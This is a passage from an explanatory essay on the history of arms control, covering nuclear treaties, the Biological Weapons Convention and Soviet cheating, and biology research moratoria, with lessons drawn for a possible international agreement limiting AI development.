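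Latter's problem has therefore returned at a much smaller scale. American scientists recently blew up a tunnel with conventional explosives to learn how to recognise a muffled test (Trevithick, 2026, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*). Yeaw calls the treaty a "fig leaf" because a country can still learn something from tests too small to detect. Whether that justifies abandoning the treaty depends on how much a country can learn from those tests, compared with what China would learn from large ones once everyone was free to hold them.

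### Limits on launchers and the move to multiple warheads

By the end of the 1960s the Soviet Union had caught up with the United States in land-based intercontinental missiles. The two countries could now cap their forces without either accepting a position far behind. In May 1972 they signed the first agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, known as SALT I. One of these froze the number of missile launchers, meaning silos on land and tubes in submarines, for five years:

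| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers on land | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Launchers in submarines at first | 656 | 740 |
| Launchers in submarines if older missiles were scrapped in exchange | 710 | 950 |

The Soviet Union got more launchers, but the agreement left out bombers, in which the United States was far ahead.

Satellites made the agreement possible. A missile silo is a large construction project that a satellite can photograph, so neither country had to admit inspectors. Each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites and not to hide its launchers from them. Around 1960 many American officials had feared that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles, but satellite photographs helped calm that fear, and by September 1961 American intelligence put the number of launchers at between 10 and 25.

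But a satellite couldn't see how many warheads were under a missile's nose cone. In 1970 the United States had begun to deploy missiles with several warheads, each of which could hit a different target. The Soviet Union followed in the mid-1970s. SALT I put no limit on warheads, so both countries went on replacing the missiles in their existing launchers:

| Missile | Launchers | Warheads on each | Total warheads |
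|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III (American, land) | 550 | 3 | 1,650 |
| Poseidon (American, submarine) | 496 | about 10 | about 4,960 |
| SS-17 (Soviet, land) | 150 | 4 | 600 |
| SS-19 (Soviet, land) | 360 | 6 | 2,160 |
| SS-18 (Soviet, land) | 308 | 10 | 3,080 |

By the mid-1980s, launchers that had once held 1,864 single-target missiles could carry about 12,450 warheads. This is a clear case of displacement in arms control.

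Putting several warheads on each missile also made the balance more dangerous. Suppose each side has 100 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be sure of destroying one silo. With one warhead per missile, the attacker uses up all 100 missiles to destroy 50. With ten warheads per missile, it needs only 20 missiles to destroy all 100. Each side then has a reason to fire first in a crisis, though missiles hidden in submarines reduce the temptation.

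The negotiators had discussed banning multiple warheads. The United States would only accept a ban with on-site inspections, which the Soviet Union refused. The Soviet proposal would have allowed flight tests to continue, which would have let Soviet engineers catch up. The American military also didn't want to give up its lead, which ended up lasting about five years. Henry Kissinger, who had overseen the talks, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about what a world with multiple-warhead missiles would be like.

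### Why the two countries limited their defences

The other agreement of May 1972 was the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. It let each country defend two sites, with up to 100 interceptor missiles at each. In 1974 the two governments reduced the limit to one site per country.

Limiting missile defences can help restrain an arms race, even though they only shoot down other weapons. Suppose a country has 1,000 warheads and a surprise attack destroys 900 of them. If the attacker has 100 perfect interceptors, it could stop all the remaining warheads, though it could have stopped only a tenth of the original force. The threatened country would have to build more warheads or plan to fire first. Its rival would answer the new warheads with more interceptors, and this cycle would have no natural end. The United States had developed missiles with multiple warheads partly to overwhelm Soviet defences.

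Attacking was also cheaper than defending. By 1962, American analysts had concluded that decoys could defeat a Soviet missile defence. Both governments could therefore expect to spend heavily on interceptors and end up no safer, which gave them a reason to agree on a cap. The United States built its one permitted site in North Dakota and closed it in 1976 after a few months of full operation.

The treaty lasted 30 years. It prohibited the national defence that President George W. Bush wanted against a few missiles from a country such as North Korea or Iran, so in December 2001 he gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal. The treaty ended in June 2002, and the next day Russia responded by abandoning START II, an agreement that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles but had never come into force.

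No major race between offence and defence followed immediately. American and Russian arsenals kept shrinking for years, and the United States put 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California, fewer than the treaty had allowed at a single site. But in 2018 President Putin presented several new weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile and an underwater drone, as Russia's response to American missile defences. Because a country can expand a nationwide defence, its rivals have to plan for a larger system than the one it has already built.

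### From START to the end of New START

Later agreements moved from freezing launchers to cutting warheads. They also brought in inspectors, whom Soviet leaders accepted in the late 1980s.

| Agreement | Limit for each side | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| SALT II (1979) | 2,250 missile launchers and bombers | Never ratified, but largely observed until 1986 |
| INF Treaty (1987) | No land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Ended in 2019 |
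| START I (1991) | 6,000 warheads, 1,600 missiles and bombers | Expired in 2009 |
| Moscow Treaty (2002) | 1,700 to 2,200 deployed warheads | Replaced by New START in 2011 |
| New START (2010) | 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers | Expired on 5 February 2026 |

In 1990 each country had more than 10,000 strategic warheads, the long-range weapons covered by these limits. New START allowed about 85% fewer, though the counting rules had changed. Such deep cuts were possible because most of those warheads added little security. In 1961 Khrushchev told McCloy that the British ambassador thought six bombs would destroy Britain, while the Soviet General Staff planned to use several dozen. A country that can already destroy its enemy after being attacked doesn't need to match every new missile. This weakens the claim that falling behind is always dangerous, at least when both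 countries have secure arsenals. Nobody has found a similar point at which more AI capability would stop being useful, so AI developers may find it harder to tolerate falling behind.

Russia stopped admitting New START inspectors and exchanging data in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, but both Russia and the United States said they were still keeping to the treaty's limits (Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026)). In September 2025, Putin offered to keep observing the limits after the treaty expired. Trump answered, "If it expires, it expires", and promised a better agreement (quoted in Salon's *We're at risk of an arms race* (2026)). His government wanted China included in the new agreement.

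China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000, including retired ones. According to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control*, Beijing insists that the other two make large cuts first. A freeze at present levels would leave China with about an eighth of either rival's total, a much worse ratio than the three fifths that Japan accepted in 1922. Equality is also harder to define among three countries than between two. If the United States insisted on as many warheads as Russia and China combined, and Russia insisted on as many as the United States, both demands could be met only if China had no warheads. Russia wants British and French warheads counted too.

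In February the two governments reportedly had a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while they talked (Lewis and Stein, *(Just Like) New START is Over*, 2026). Kommersant reported in August that there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in making new proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* [roughly, "How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good"], 2026). On 19 November Trump, Putin and China's leader, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks, but they set no date and didn't mention a treaty to reduce arsenals (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

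Fearon's model predicts that governments will hold out for better terms when they expect an agreement to last, and Trump's refusal looks like an example. But New START also ended for a simpler reason, which helped end the ABM Treaty too. An agreement in an open-ended race has to survive the arrival of new competitors, and in both cases the United States had agreed to limits with one rival and later wanted to arm itself against others.

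### Did the treaties change anything?

Sceptics argue that arms control agreements only write down what governments would have done anyway. The strategist Colin Gray called it a paradox that countries can agree on arms control only when they have little need for it. Much of this history fits the sceptics' view. The superpowers gave up atmospheric tests when they could test underground. The United States had stopped adding land-based launchers by 1967, five years before it promised to. Neither country gave up multiple warheads while it still wanted them, and the ABM Treaty limited defences that didn't work very well. The largest cuts came as the Cold War was ending.

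The usual reply is that a government's preferences depend on what it expects its rival to do. Two governments may both prefer restraint, as in the prisoner's dilemma, and an agreement that records this preference can still change what they do. Kennedy's behaviour in 1961 is good evidence for this. He had put off tests for months. After the Soviet Union resumed testing, he called the American stockpile ["wholly adequate"](#) for the country's defence, yet he ordered tests within days. "What choice did we have?" he asked his ambassador to the United Nations.

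Some agreements also took away weapons that governments plainly valued. The INF Treaty eliminated a whole category of missiles (Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge*), and the two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 of them, many only a few years old. In 1963 the American Joint Chiefs had wanted to go on testing "in all environments", but they lost that argument. Counting rules, data exchanges and satellite photographs gave planners on each side less reason to prepare for the worst. It is harder to show how many weapons these measures prevented, because nobody knows what the two countries would have built without them.

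The sceptics seem right that the treaties seldom stopped a government from building something it badly wanted. They explain less well why governments so often made their restraint depend on the other side's conduct, even when no treaty was in force. SALT II and the comprehensive test ban both led to this kind of restraint, though neither ever became binding.

The end of New START will test the argument. Both countries can add warheads fairly quickly. Many American land-based missiles, for example, carry one warhead but were designed for three. Russia's envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, claims that Washington let the treaty lapse to use this spare capacity (Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear* (2026)). If neither country deploys many more warheads over the next few years, the treaty probably just recorded limits they already wanted, and if both do,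 it was probably holding them back. However, China's growing arsenal would give the United States a reason to add warheads either way.

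## The ban on biological weapons

American and Soviet negotiators left underground tests and multiple warheads out of their agreements partly because they couldn't agree on how to verify limits on them. But in 1972 governments banned all biological weapons, which use germs or toxins to cause disease, without any inspections. The Soviet Union signed the ban and secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in the world. Most other countries, as far as anyone knows, have gone without these weapons for half a century.

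### Why the United States gave up its weapons

By 1969 the American military had approved seven biological agents for use, and plants such as the one at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, could make 650 tons of agent a month, according to Davis (1999) in *Nuclear blindness*. On 25 November that year President Nixon renounced biological weapons without asking any other country to do the same, and in February 1970 he renounced toxins too. Over the next three years the United States destroyed its stocks but continued defensive research. Nixon stopped the programme just as 25 years of work had succeeded, according to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology.

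Nixon's government described the weapons as unpredictable and of little military use. A cloud of germs drifts with the wind, takes days to make people ill and may infect the attacker's own side. The United States also already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Nixon's advisers worried, too, that an American programme might show poorer countries a cheap alternative to nuclear weapons for killing on a huge scale.

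Davis disputes the first reason. He says that the American programme had produced usable weapons and that Nixon's announcement gave the false impression that it hadn't. But a weapon can work and still add little to the strength of a country with thousands of nuclear warheads.

Nixon also decided to support a British draft treaty, as the notes to Kissinger's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* record. Negotiators had always dealt with chemical and biological weapons together, but Britain proposed banning biological weapons separately. According to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the Soviet Union opposed this until 1971, then worked out the final wording with the United States. Nixon signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972, and it took effect on 26 March 1975 (*Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*).

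The treaty forbids countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological agents for hostile purposes. It allows work on the same agents for medicine or defence, so whether a tank of anthrax is legal depends on what its owner intends to do with it, and the treaty set up no inspectorate to check. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) calls the treaty essentially "a gentleman's agreement with diplomatic trappings".

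### Why the Soviet Union cheated

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s, but by the late 1960s the programme had stagnated. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes a faction in the defence ministry that thought the programme wasn't "solving problems" and saw no need for biological weapons when the country's nuclear forces were growing. These officials had reached much the same view as Nixon.

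Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, saw Soviet biology falling behind the West, and Zilinskas thinks he decided that only the military would pay to catch up. Ovchinnikov supposedly said that the party leadership would refuse money for ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support." He won over General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme. Genetic engineering gave the two men a new argument, that the Americans were bound to use it to make new germs. The government decided on a large new programme sometime between 1969 and 1971, shortly before it signed the treaty.

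Many Soviet officials didn't believe that the United States had stopped. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former American weapons laboratories, which were becoming cancer research centres, and complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB told Soviet weapons scientists that the American programme was continuing. American intelligence had encouraged this belief in the late 1960s with a deception campaign that falsely implied the United States had a secret biological weapons programme. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the campaign "a horrendous mistake", as quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

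In a repeated game, the threat to resume racing deters a player from cheating only if that player believes the other has stopped. Soviet officials who thought the Americans were still racing had nothing to lose by cheating. The heads of Soviet intelligence probably knew that the Americans had stopped, but Zilinskas notes that they often exaggerated American strength to win money for the military.

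The new programme was hidden inside Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make medicines and other civilian products. Davis estimates that it employed at least 50,000 people at its height, and that civilian work never made up much more than 15% of the activity at any of its 52 sites. The defence ministry's own facilities probably employed another 15,000. At least nine sites could each produce hundreds of tons of agent. Scientists bred germs that resisted several antibiotics, and before 1985 the military had plague warheads available for intercontinental missiles.

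### The anthrax leak and the discovery

In spring 1979 anthrax broke out in the city of Sverdlovsk. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, someone at a military laboratory there had removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and not replaced it, and the machines ran for several hours without it. Soviet reports listed 66 deaths among 96 cases, while witnesses spoke of about 105 deaths. The exact number is unknown, partly because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records.

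The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. After British and West German newspapers reported the outbreak, American intelligence reviewed its satellite pictures and signal intercepts from that spring. It found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the laboratory, according to the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington. In 1980 American analysts concluded that a weapons facility had leaked, but some allied experts disagreed. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) later provided much better evidence. Most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the laboratory, livestock had died further along the same line, and the wind had blown in that direction shortly before the outbreak.

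Even a fatal accident did not expose the programme, although American analysts explained the accident correctly within about a year. Western governments learned the programme's scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected in 1989, 17 years after the Soviet Union signed the treaty. If a round in the earlier model lasts a year, restraint could survive a detection delay of at most 13 years, even in a race with no chance of ending.

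According to Hoffman's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010), Soviet leaders debated what to do about the cover-up as American and British protests continued. The first Western team visited Biopreparat in January 1991. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that military researchers had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak (Los Angeles Times, *Soviet Germ Lab Caused Epidemic in ’79*, 1992). That September a Russian deputy foreign minister told reporters that the Soviet Union had violated the treaty and that offensive work had run "from 1946 until March of 1992" (Los Angeles Times, 1992).

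The punishment was mild. The United States and Britain pressed Russia to stop, and Western governments then helped to convert Biopreparat's laboratories to civilian work. The United States didn't rebuild its own biological weapons. It had given them up because it saw little use for them, so resuming production would have been an expensive way to punish Russia. Countries give up a weapon more easily when it has little value to them, but their threat to build it again is weaker for the same reason.

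Since Vladimir Putin came to power, Russian officials have also taken back part of the country's confession, saying that the Soviet programme was purely defensive. Russia had promised to let American and British experts into its military biological institutes, but never did. Zilinskas sees no sign that Russia means to scale the institutes back, and nobody outside can confirm that they have stopped offensive work.

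The United States was far behind in biological weapons for nearly twenty years without obvious harm. Zilinskas thinks Soviet planners mainly saw the weapons as a way to sicken survivors of a nuclear war. The Soviet Union couldn't use them to deter or threaten anyone without revealing that it had broken the treaty. This is some evidence against the claim that falling behind is always dangerous, though only for a weapon that added little to a nuclear arsenal.

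### Why most countries abstained

Biological weapons didn't spread as widely as many people had feared, and CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) gives the treaty much of the credit. But the treaty's effect is hard to separate from countries' lack of interest in the weapons. The United States and Britain already had nuclear weapons. The United States had started destroying its biological weapons before there was a treaty, and Leitenberg notes that Britain had given up its programme too.

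Low military value is a weaker explanation for restraint by countries without nuclear weapons, which had more reason to want a cheap substitute. Some may have held back because of revulsion, fear of retaliation or lack of skill, and others may have undiscovered programmes.

Iraq did want the substitute, and its government says that it began work by 1974, two years after it signed the treaty. By the end of 1990 it had made 84,250 litres of anthrax spores and about 380,000 litres of botulinum toxin, partly with equipment from vaccine factories. According to Iraqi statements, it had also deployed 25 missiles with biological warheads. After Iraq's defeat in 1991, United Nations inspectors searched the country with much greater powers than a treaty would normally give. Davis wrote in 1999 that the inspectors still had no confidence that Iraq had given up its programme. After the American-led invasion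 in 2003, search teams found no biological weapons. Dual-use equipment had helped Iraq to hide its programme, and later made it hard to confirm that the programme had ended.

### The attempts to add inspections

In the 1990s members of the treaty began negotiating a verification protocol. The talks ended in 2001, when the United States refused to support the draft. Some experts now doubt that true verification is possible. Fluegel explains that the same equipment and processes can make a medicine or a weapon, so an observer can't immediately tell legitimate research from a secret weapons programme.

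Members put verification back on the agenda in 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. They encouraged it to finish by the end of 2025, but it didn't. In September 2025 President Trump told the United Nations that his government would lead an effort to enforce the treaty with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Russia called the idea brilliant. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* is more sceptical, noting that the United States had opposed verification for more than two decades. Fluegel found that the American government had done nothing further by December 2025. He reports that experts disagree about how useful AI would be for verification, but none expects it to solve the problem by itself.

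CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the draft text by the end of the working group's August 2026 session. A system of inspections is further off than this percentage might suggest. The part on verification mostly covers what a future working group should discuss, and the United States questioned whether any arrangements should be legally binding. Iran and Russia had raised objections at earlier sessions. Importing countries want a way to challenge refusals to sell them biological equipment, while exporting countries want to keep control of that decision. The agreed passages count only if every member accepts the whole report.

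The last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, before a review conference in 2027 (NTI, *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up*). Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who chaired the 2022 conference, said in August that he was optimistic, but that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Meanwhile, the technology is advancing. The working group's chair told delegates that researchers had recently used AI to design viruses unlike any seen in nature.

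### Would an AI agreement fare better?

An agreement to limit AI research would face the same problem, and in some ways it would be harder to solve. Biopreparat had to pretend that it was making medicines, but an AI company wouldn't need a cover story, because research that makes a model better at writing commercial software can also make it better at hacking or at AI research. Much of this work is ideas and code, which a small team can develop in an ordinary office.

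The temptation to cheat on an AI agreement would also be greater. Soviet leaders broke a treaty to build weapons that some of their officials considered unnecessary, whereas the US Treasury Secretary thinks that nothing else would matter if China got far ahead in AI. Governments would depend on experts to tell them whether a rival was cheating, and some of those experts' budgets would grow with the threat, as Ovchinnikov's did.

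The treaty's main weakness is that it bans a purpose, so inspectors who find anthrax have to work out what it is for. An AI agreement could instead limit something measurable, such as the computing power used to train a model, whatever the model was for. Training a frontier model takes enormous data centres, which are much harder to disguise than a weapons laboratory in a vaccine plant, and several proposals would track the chips inside them.

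A cap on computing power would require governments to give up more than the ban on biological weapons did. The 1972 treaty did not restrict medicine, so governments gave up only the weapons. A cap would hold back civilian and military AI together, which makes it easier to check but harder to accept. A country could also evade it by finding more efficient methods in secret.

Nixon's government gave up biological weapons partly because it considered them unpredictable, and an AI system that its developers can't control is unpredictable too. If governments became convinced that nobody could control systems above a certain level of capability, they would have little reason to build one and might hold back even without inspections.

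The Soviet case shows how fragile that judgement can be. Zilinskas reasons that smallpox and plague would have suited an attack on North America, an ocean away, while an attack on neighbouring China called for something less likely to spread back into the Soviet Union. Planners who think like this believe they can manage the risk of an uncontrollable weapon, and a government might likewise persuade itself that it could contain a dangerous AI system. Soviet officials who doubted the value of germ weapons in the late 1960s had lost the argument by 1971, because genetic engineering promised better ones. AI capabilities are changing at least as fast. An agreement without inspections might therefore hold only while both governments expected the banned systems to be useless to their owners.

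## Research moratoria in biology

Biologists have several times held back from research they expected to be useful, at first without inspectors. In 1974 they put off certain experiments in genetic engineering. From 2014 to 2017 the US government paused funding for experiments that might make some viruses more dangerous. Since 2015 most scientists in the field have opposed making babies from gene-edited embryos, and since 2024 many have opposed building "mirror" bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary life.

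| | Who held back | What they stopped | What ended the pause, or would end it | Breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Molecular biologists in many countries | Two types of experiment | A conference that agreed on precautions, after 7 months | None known |
| Virus experiments, 2014–17 | US government, as funder | New money for experiments on three kinds of virus | A policy for reviewing such projects, after 38 months | None established, one disputed case |
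| Heritable genome editing, since 2015 | Most scientists, with laws against it in 70 countries | Pregnancies from edited embryos | Evidence of safety and broad public agreement | He Jiankui, 2018 |
| Mirror life, since 2024 | Scientists and some funders | Work aimed at making a mirror organism | Compelling evidence that it would not be dangerous | None known |

### The Berg letter and Asilomar

Recombinant DNA combines genetic material from different sources, often different species. By the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues had put a small ring of DNA carrying an antibiotic-resistance gene into E. coli, a bacterium that commonly lives in the human gut. The ring copied itself there and the gene worked. Other scientists worried that such bacteria might escape and spread resistance, toxins or cancer genes. The National Academy of Sciences asked for advice from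 Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist who had already put off one of his own experiments because he couldn't be sure it was safe for his staff.

In their July 1974 letter *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists around the world to defer experiments that would give bacteria new resistance or toxin genes, and experiments that would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They asked scientists only to think carefully before joining other animal DNA to bacterial DNA. Cohen and Boyer, who had the most to lose from a delay, were among the letter's 11 signatories.

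According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, many scientists protested but all of them observed the moratorium. This can only apply to open research, not to the secret Soviet weapons programme. Scientists in open research had little reason to break the pause, because they would have gained little without publishing their results, and publishing would have revealed the breach.

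The letter asked for a pause until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found ways to stop the molecules from spreading. It also called for an international meeting early the next year. About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975, along with lawyers and 16 journalists. The scientists agreed, though not unanimously, that most of the research should resume with precautions that matched the risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) described four levels of containment. The lowest required little more than lab coats and a ban on eating in the laboratory, while the highest required air locks and showers. The participants also planned to use weakened bacteria that could hardly multiply outside a laboratory. They continued to defer a few experiments, such as copying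 DNA from highly dangerous germs.

In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these ideas into detailed guidelines. For some experiments, scientists had to use bacteria so weak that only one in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. Legislators proposed laws, but none passed. NIH paid for most of the research, so it could enforce the guidelines by withholding money. Within a few years, experience had shown that the dangers were minimal, and NIH could relax the guidelines.

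The meeting was less orderly than its reputation suggests. In Ornes (2026), *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, the historian Luis Campos says that participants didn't start setting guidelines until the lawyers brought up liability.

### Why an exit condition helped

Scientists who joined the 1974 pause knew roughly when a meeting would review it and what that meeting would have to decide. Good containment would be enough to end the pause, even without proof that recombinant DNA was harmless. Everyone could then restart under the same rules, so a laboratory that waited had little reason to fear falling permanently behind.

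Genetic engineering has no natural point of completion. The participants at Asilomar said that nobody could foresee every future experiment, and they recommended annual meetings to reassess the risks. A pause until the field was finished, or until every possible experiment was known to be safe, would never have ended, but the moratorium could end once scientists had a procedure for judging each new experiment. That procedure had to keep working as long as the research continued.

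This is harder if each advance creates a new kind of danger. Scientists learned a good deal about the next experiment with weakened bacteria from earlier ones, but tests of one AI model may provide much less information about a far more capable successor.

### The pause on virus experiments

In 2012 two research groups reported that they had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. The Congressional Research Service (2025) says scientists then imposed a 60-day moratorium on themselves, but Akst, in *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*, says it lasted a year.

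On 17 October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the US government paused new funding for some of the research often called gain-of-function. The pause covered experiments that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals, or better at spreading among them through the air. The government also asked scientists who already had grants for such work to stop voluntarily (NIH, *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects*, 2014). NIH first identified 18 projects that might be affected (U.S. Government, 2014). The head of a funding agency could exempt research that was urgently necessary for public health or national security.

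The pause was to end when the government adopted a policy for funding such work, which it expected to take 12 months. This exit condition was clear but had no firm deadline, and the government took more than three years to meet it. Its advisers commissioned a 1,000-page assessment and finished their recommendations in June 2016, according to CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*. When NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, officials still hadn't decided what to do about a handful of the halted studies, as *NIH lifts 3-year ban on funding risky virus studies* reported.

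The new policy sent the riskiest proposals to a review group in the Department of Health and Human Services. The department lists only four projects that the group has reviewed. Two of them had been on hold since 2014, and NIH released their money in 2019 after the scientists accepted changes. In the meantime, their laboratories could spend the grants on safer research, which must have made the wait easier. The group rejected the dangerous parts of the other two projects, which it received in 2019 and 2024.

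Some scientists also used the pause to prepare. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had led one of the bird flu studies, told CIDRAP that his team had been looking for important mutations without using live virus. It now planned to test how those mutations affected the virus itself.

The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch pointed out a weakness in the new policy, which required scientists to show that no safer method could answer their question equally well. If the question is whether one particular strain could easily evolve to spread between ferrets, only a dangerous experiment can answer it with certainty. Lipsitch thought the answer wasn't very useful, because every strain in nature is different. For the same reason, scientists will never run out of strains to propose testing, and reviewers will always have more proposals to assess.

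Critics also dispute whether NIH applied the pause properly. An NIH committee decided that some coronavirus experiments in Wuhan, China, fell outside it. *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, published by the advocacy group U.S. Right to Know, says that some of the resulting viruses later proved more harmful to mice carrying human genes. Those results don't settle whether the committee was wrong, because the pause covered experiments that scientists could reasonably expect to have such results, and people can disagree about what was reasonable to expect.

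The 2017 policy did not settle the matter for long. In May 2025 President Trump ordered tighter restrictions, and in June NIH began suspending projects it considered dangerous. In September, Reason (2025) reported that the government had missed its own deadlines for a new policy. The government published one on 28 July 2026. Bhattacharya (2026), in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, calls it the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research.

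Like the pause of 2014, the new policy works through federal funding, but it covers more than three kinds of virus. It bans funding for work on any biological agent or toxin that could seriously harm society, if the work carries a substantial risk of one of seven results, such as making a germ easier to spread or harder to treat. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, notes that the projects suspended in 2025 must wait until agencies issue their detailed guidance, which was due in late November 2026.

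### Gene-edited babies

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so the resulting child can pass the change on. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington said that using it to make babies would be irresponsible until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed that it was appropriate. Scientists can test for safety, but nobody has defined how much agreement would be enough or who would decide that society had reached it.

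In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. Other scientists condemned him. China tightened its law and imprisoned him for three years, according to *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025). He has since returned to gene-editing research without the Chinese government's support.

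The restraint continued after one breach. In March 2019, specialists from seven countries called in the journal Nature for a global moratorium on making genetically modified children and for an international system of oversight (quoted in Genetic Literacy Project's *Call for moratorium on heritable gene editing*, 2019). In May 2025, three organisations that represent gene-therapy scientists and companies asked for a ten-year moratorium. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) quotes one of their leaders, Bruce Levine, as saying that for at least ten years scientists will lack the tools to make the practice safe.

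These companies also have a commercial reason to want restraint. They develop treatments that edit a patient's non-reproductive cells, so the patient can't pass the changes on to children. The three organisations warn that editing embryos too soon could damage the credibility of the whole field.

A ten-year moratorium sets an end date, but the technology may not develop on that schedule. *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026) describes two new studies of human embryos that used base editing, a more precise method that can change a single letter of DNA. Amander Clark, a biologist who wasn't involved, said that six years earlier she had thought editing embryos was "a non-starter", but that it might now become possible for treating disease. Most scientists still consider it premature.

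Companies are already preparing for that possibility. Preventive, a startup in San Francisco, has raised about $30 million and says it won't begin human trials until it has shown that embryo editing is safe, according to Business Standard (2025). Origin Genomics, in New York, is testing its editing tools on cells from donated embryos. Its chief executive, Cathy Tie, hopes the results will persuade Congress to let regulators consider trials, according to NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026). Bootstrap Bio and Manhattan Genomics have closed because of money problems and internal conflict, according to the Center for Genetics and Society. The law professor Alta Charo worries that clinics will offer embryo editing in countries with looser rules.

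### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands, but life almost always uses only one. In 2019 many synthetic biologists wanted to build a bacterium from the opposite forms, partly to learn how cells work and partly to make long-lasting drugs. That year the US National Science Foundation gave $4 million to a group with this aim, and public funders in China and Germany supported related research.

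The researchers changed their minds after talking to people in other fields. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, began to suspect that a mirror bacterium could cause unstoppable infections. In 2022 he took his worries to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman asked ecologists and immunologists, and none could reassure him. Over the next two years a growing group tried to disprove the danger and failed, according to Ornes. The group included Kate Adamala, who had shared the first National Science Foundation grant for the work.

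In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues recommended in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that nobody create a mirror organism unless compelling evidence emerged that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shape of their molecules, so they might not respond to a mirror bacterium. The viruses that normally kill bacteria couldn't infect it either. It might therefore spread through many ecosystems and kill people, animals and plants. The 38 scientists thought building one was at least a decade away.

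They also ruled out relying on better containment, which had ended the pause of 1974. Scientists could design a mirror bacterium that needed special nutrients to survive, but it might evolve to do without them, and someone else could fairly easily remove the safeguard once the bacterium existed. Scientists can still look for evidence without building a mirror bacterium, for example by testing how immune cells respond to individual mirror molecules.

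Scientists have held back from making mirror bacteria for two years without a formal moratorium. Ireland (2026) reports in *Danger in the mirror* that the scientists who issued the warning don't believe anyone is now trying to make them. Several American funders have refused to pay for such work, and UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a global moratorium. But *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Homeland Security Newswire's summary of a RAND report, says that some laboratories have declared that they aim to build a mirror cell. Both accounts can be true if those laboratories haven't started building the cell itself.

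Meanwhile, the components of mirror life are improving. In March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisory board noted that laboratories had already built several, including enzymes, according to BBC Science Focus. Scientists disagree most about the mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the structure that makes proteins in cells. Adamala would stop short of building one, because she thinks the remaining steps to a living organism would be fairly straightforward. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, wants to develop one because it could make some drugs more efficiently. He supports caution but said in Chemistry World's *Pause work on 'mirror life', recommends panel of international experts* that he didn't expect anyone to make a complete mirror bacterium in the foreseeable future.

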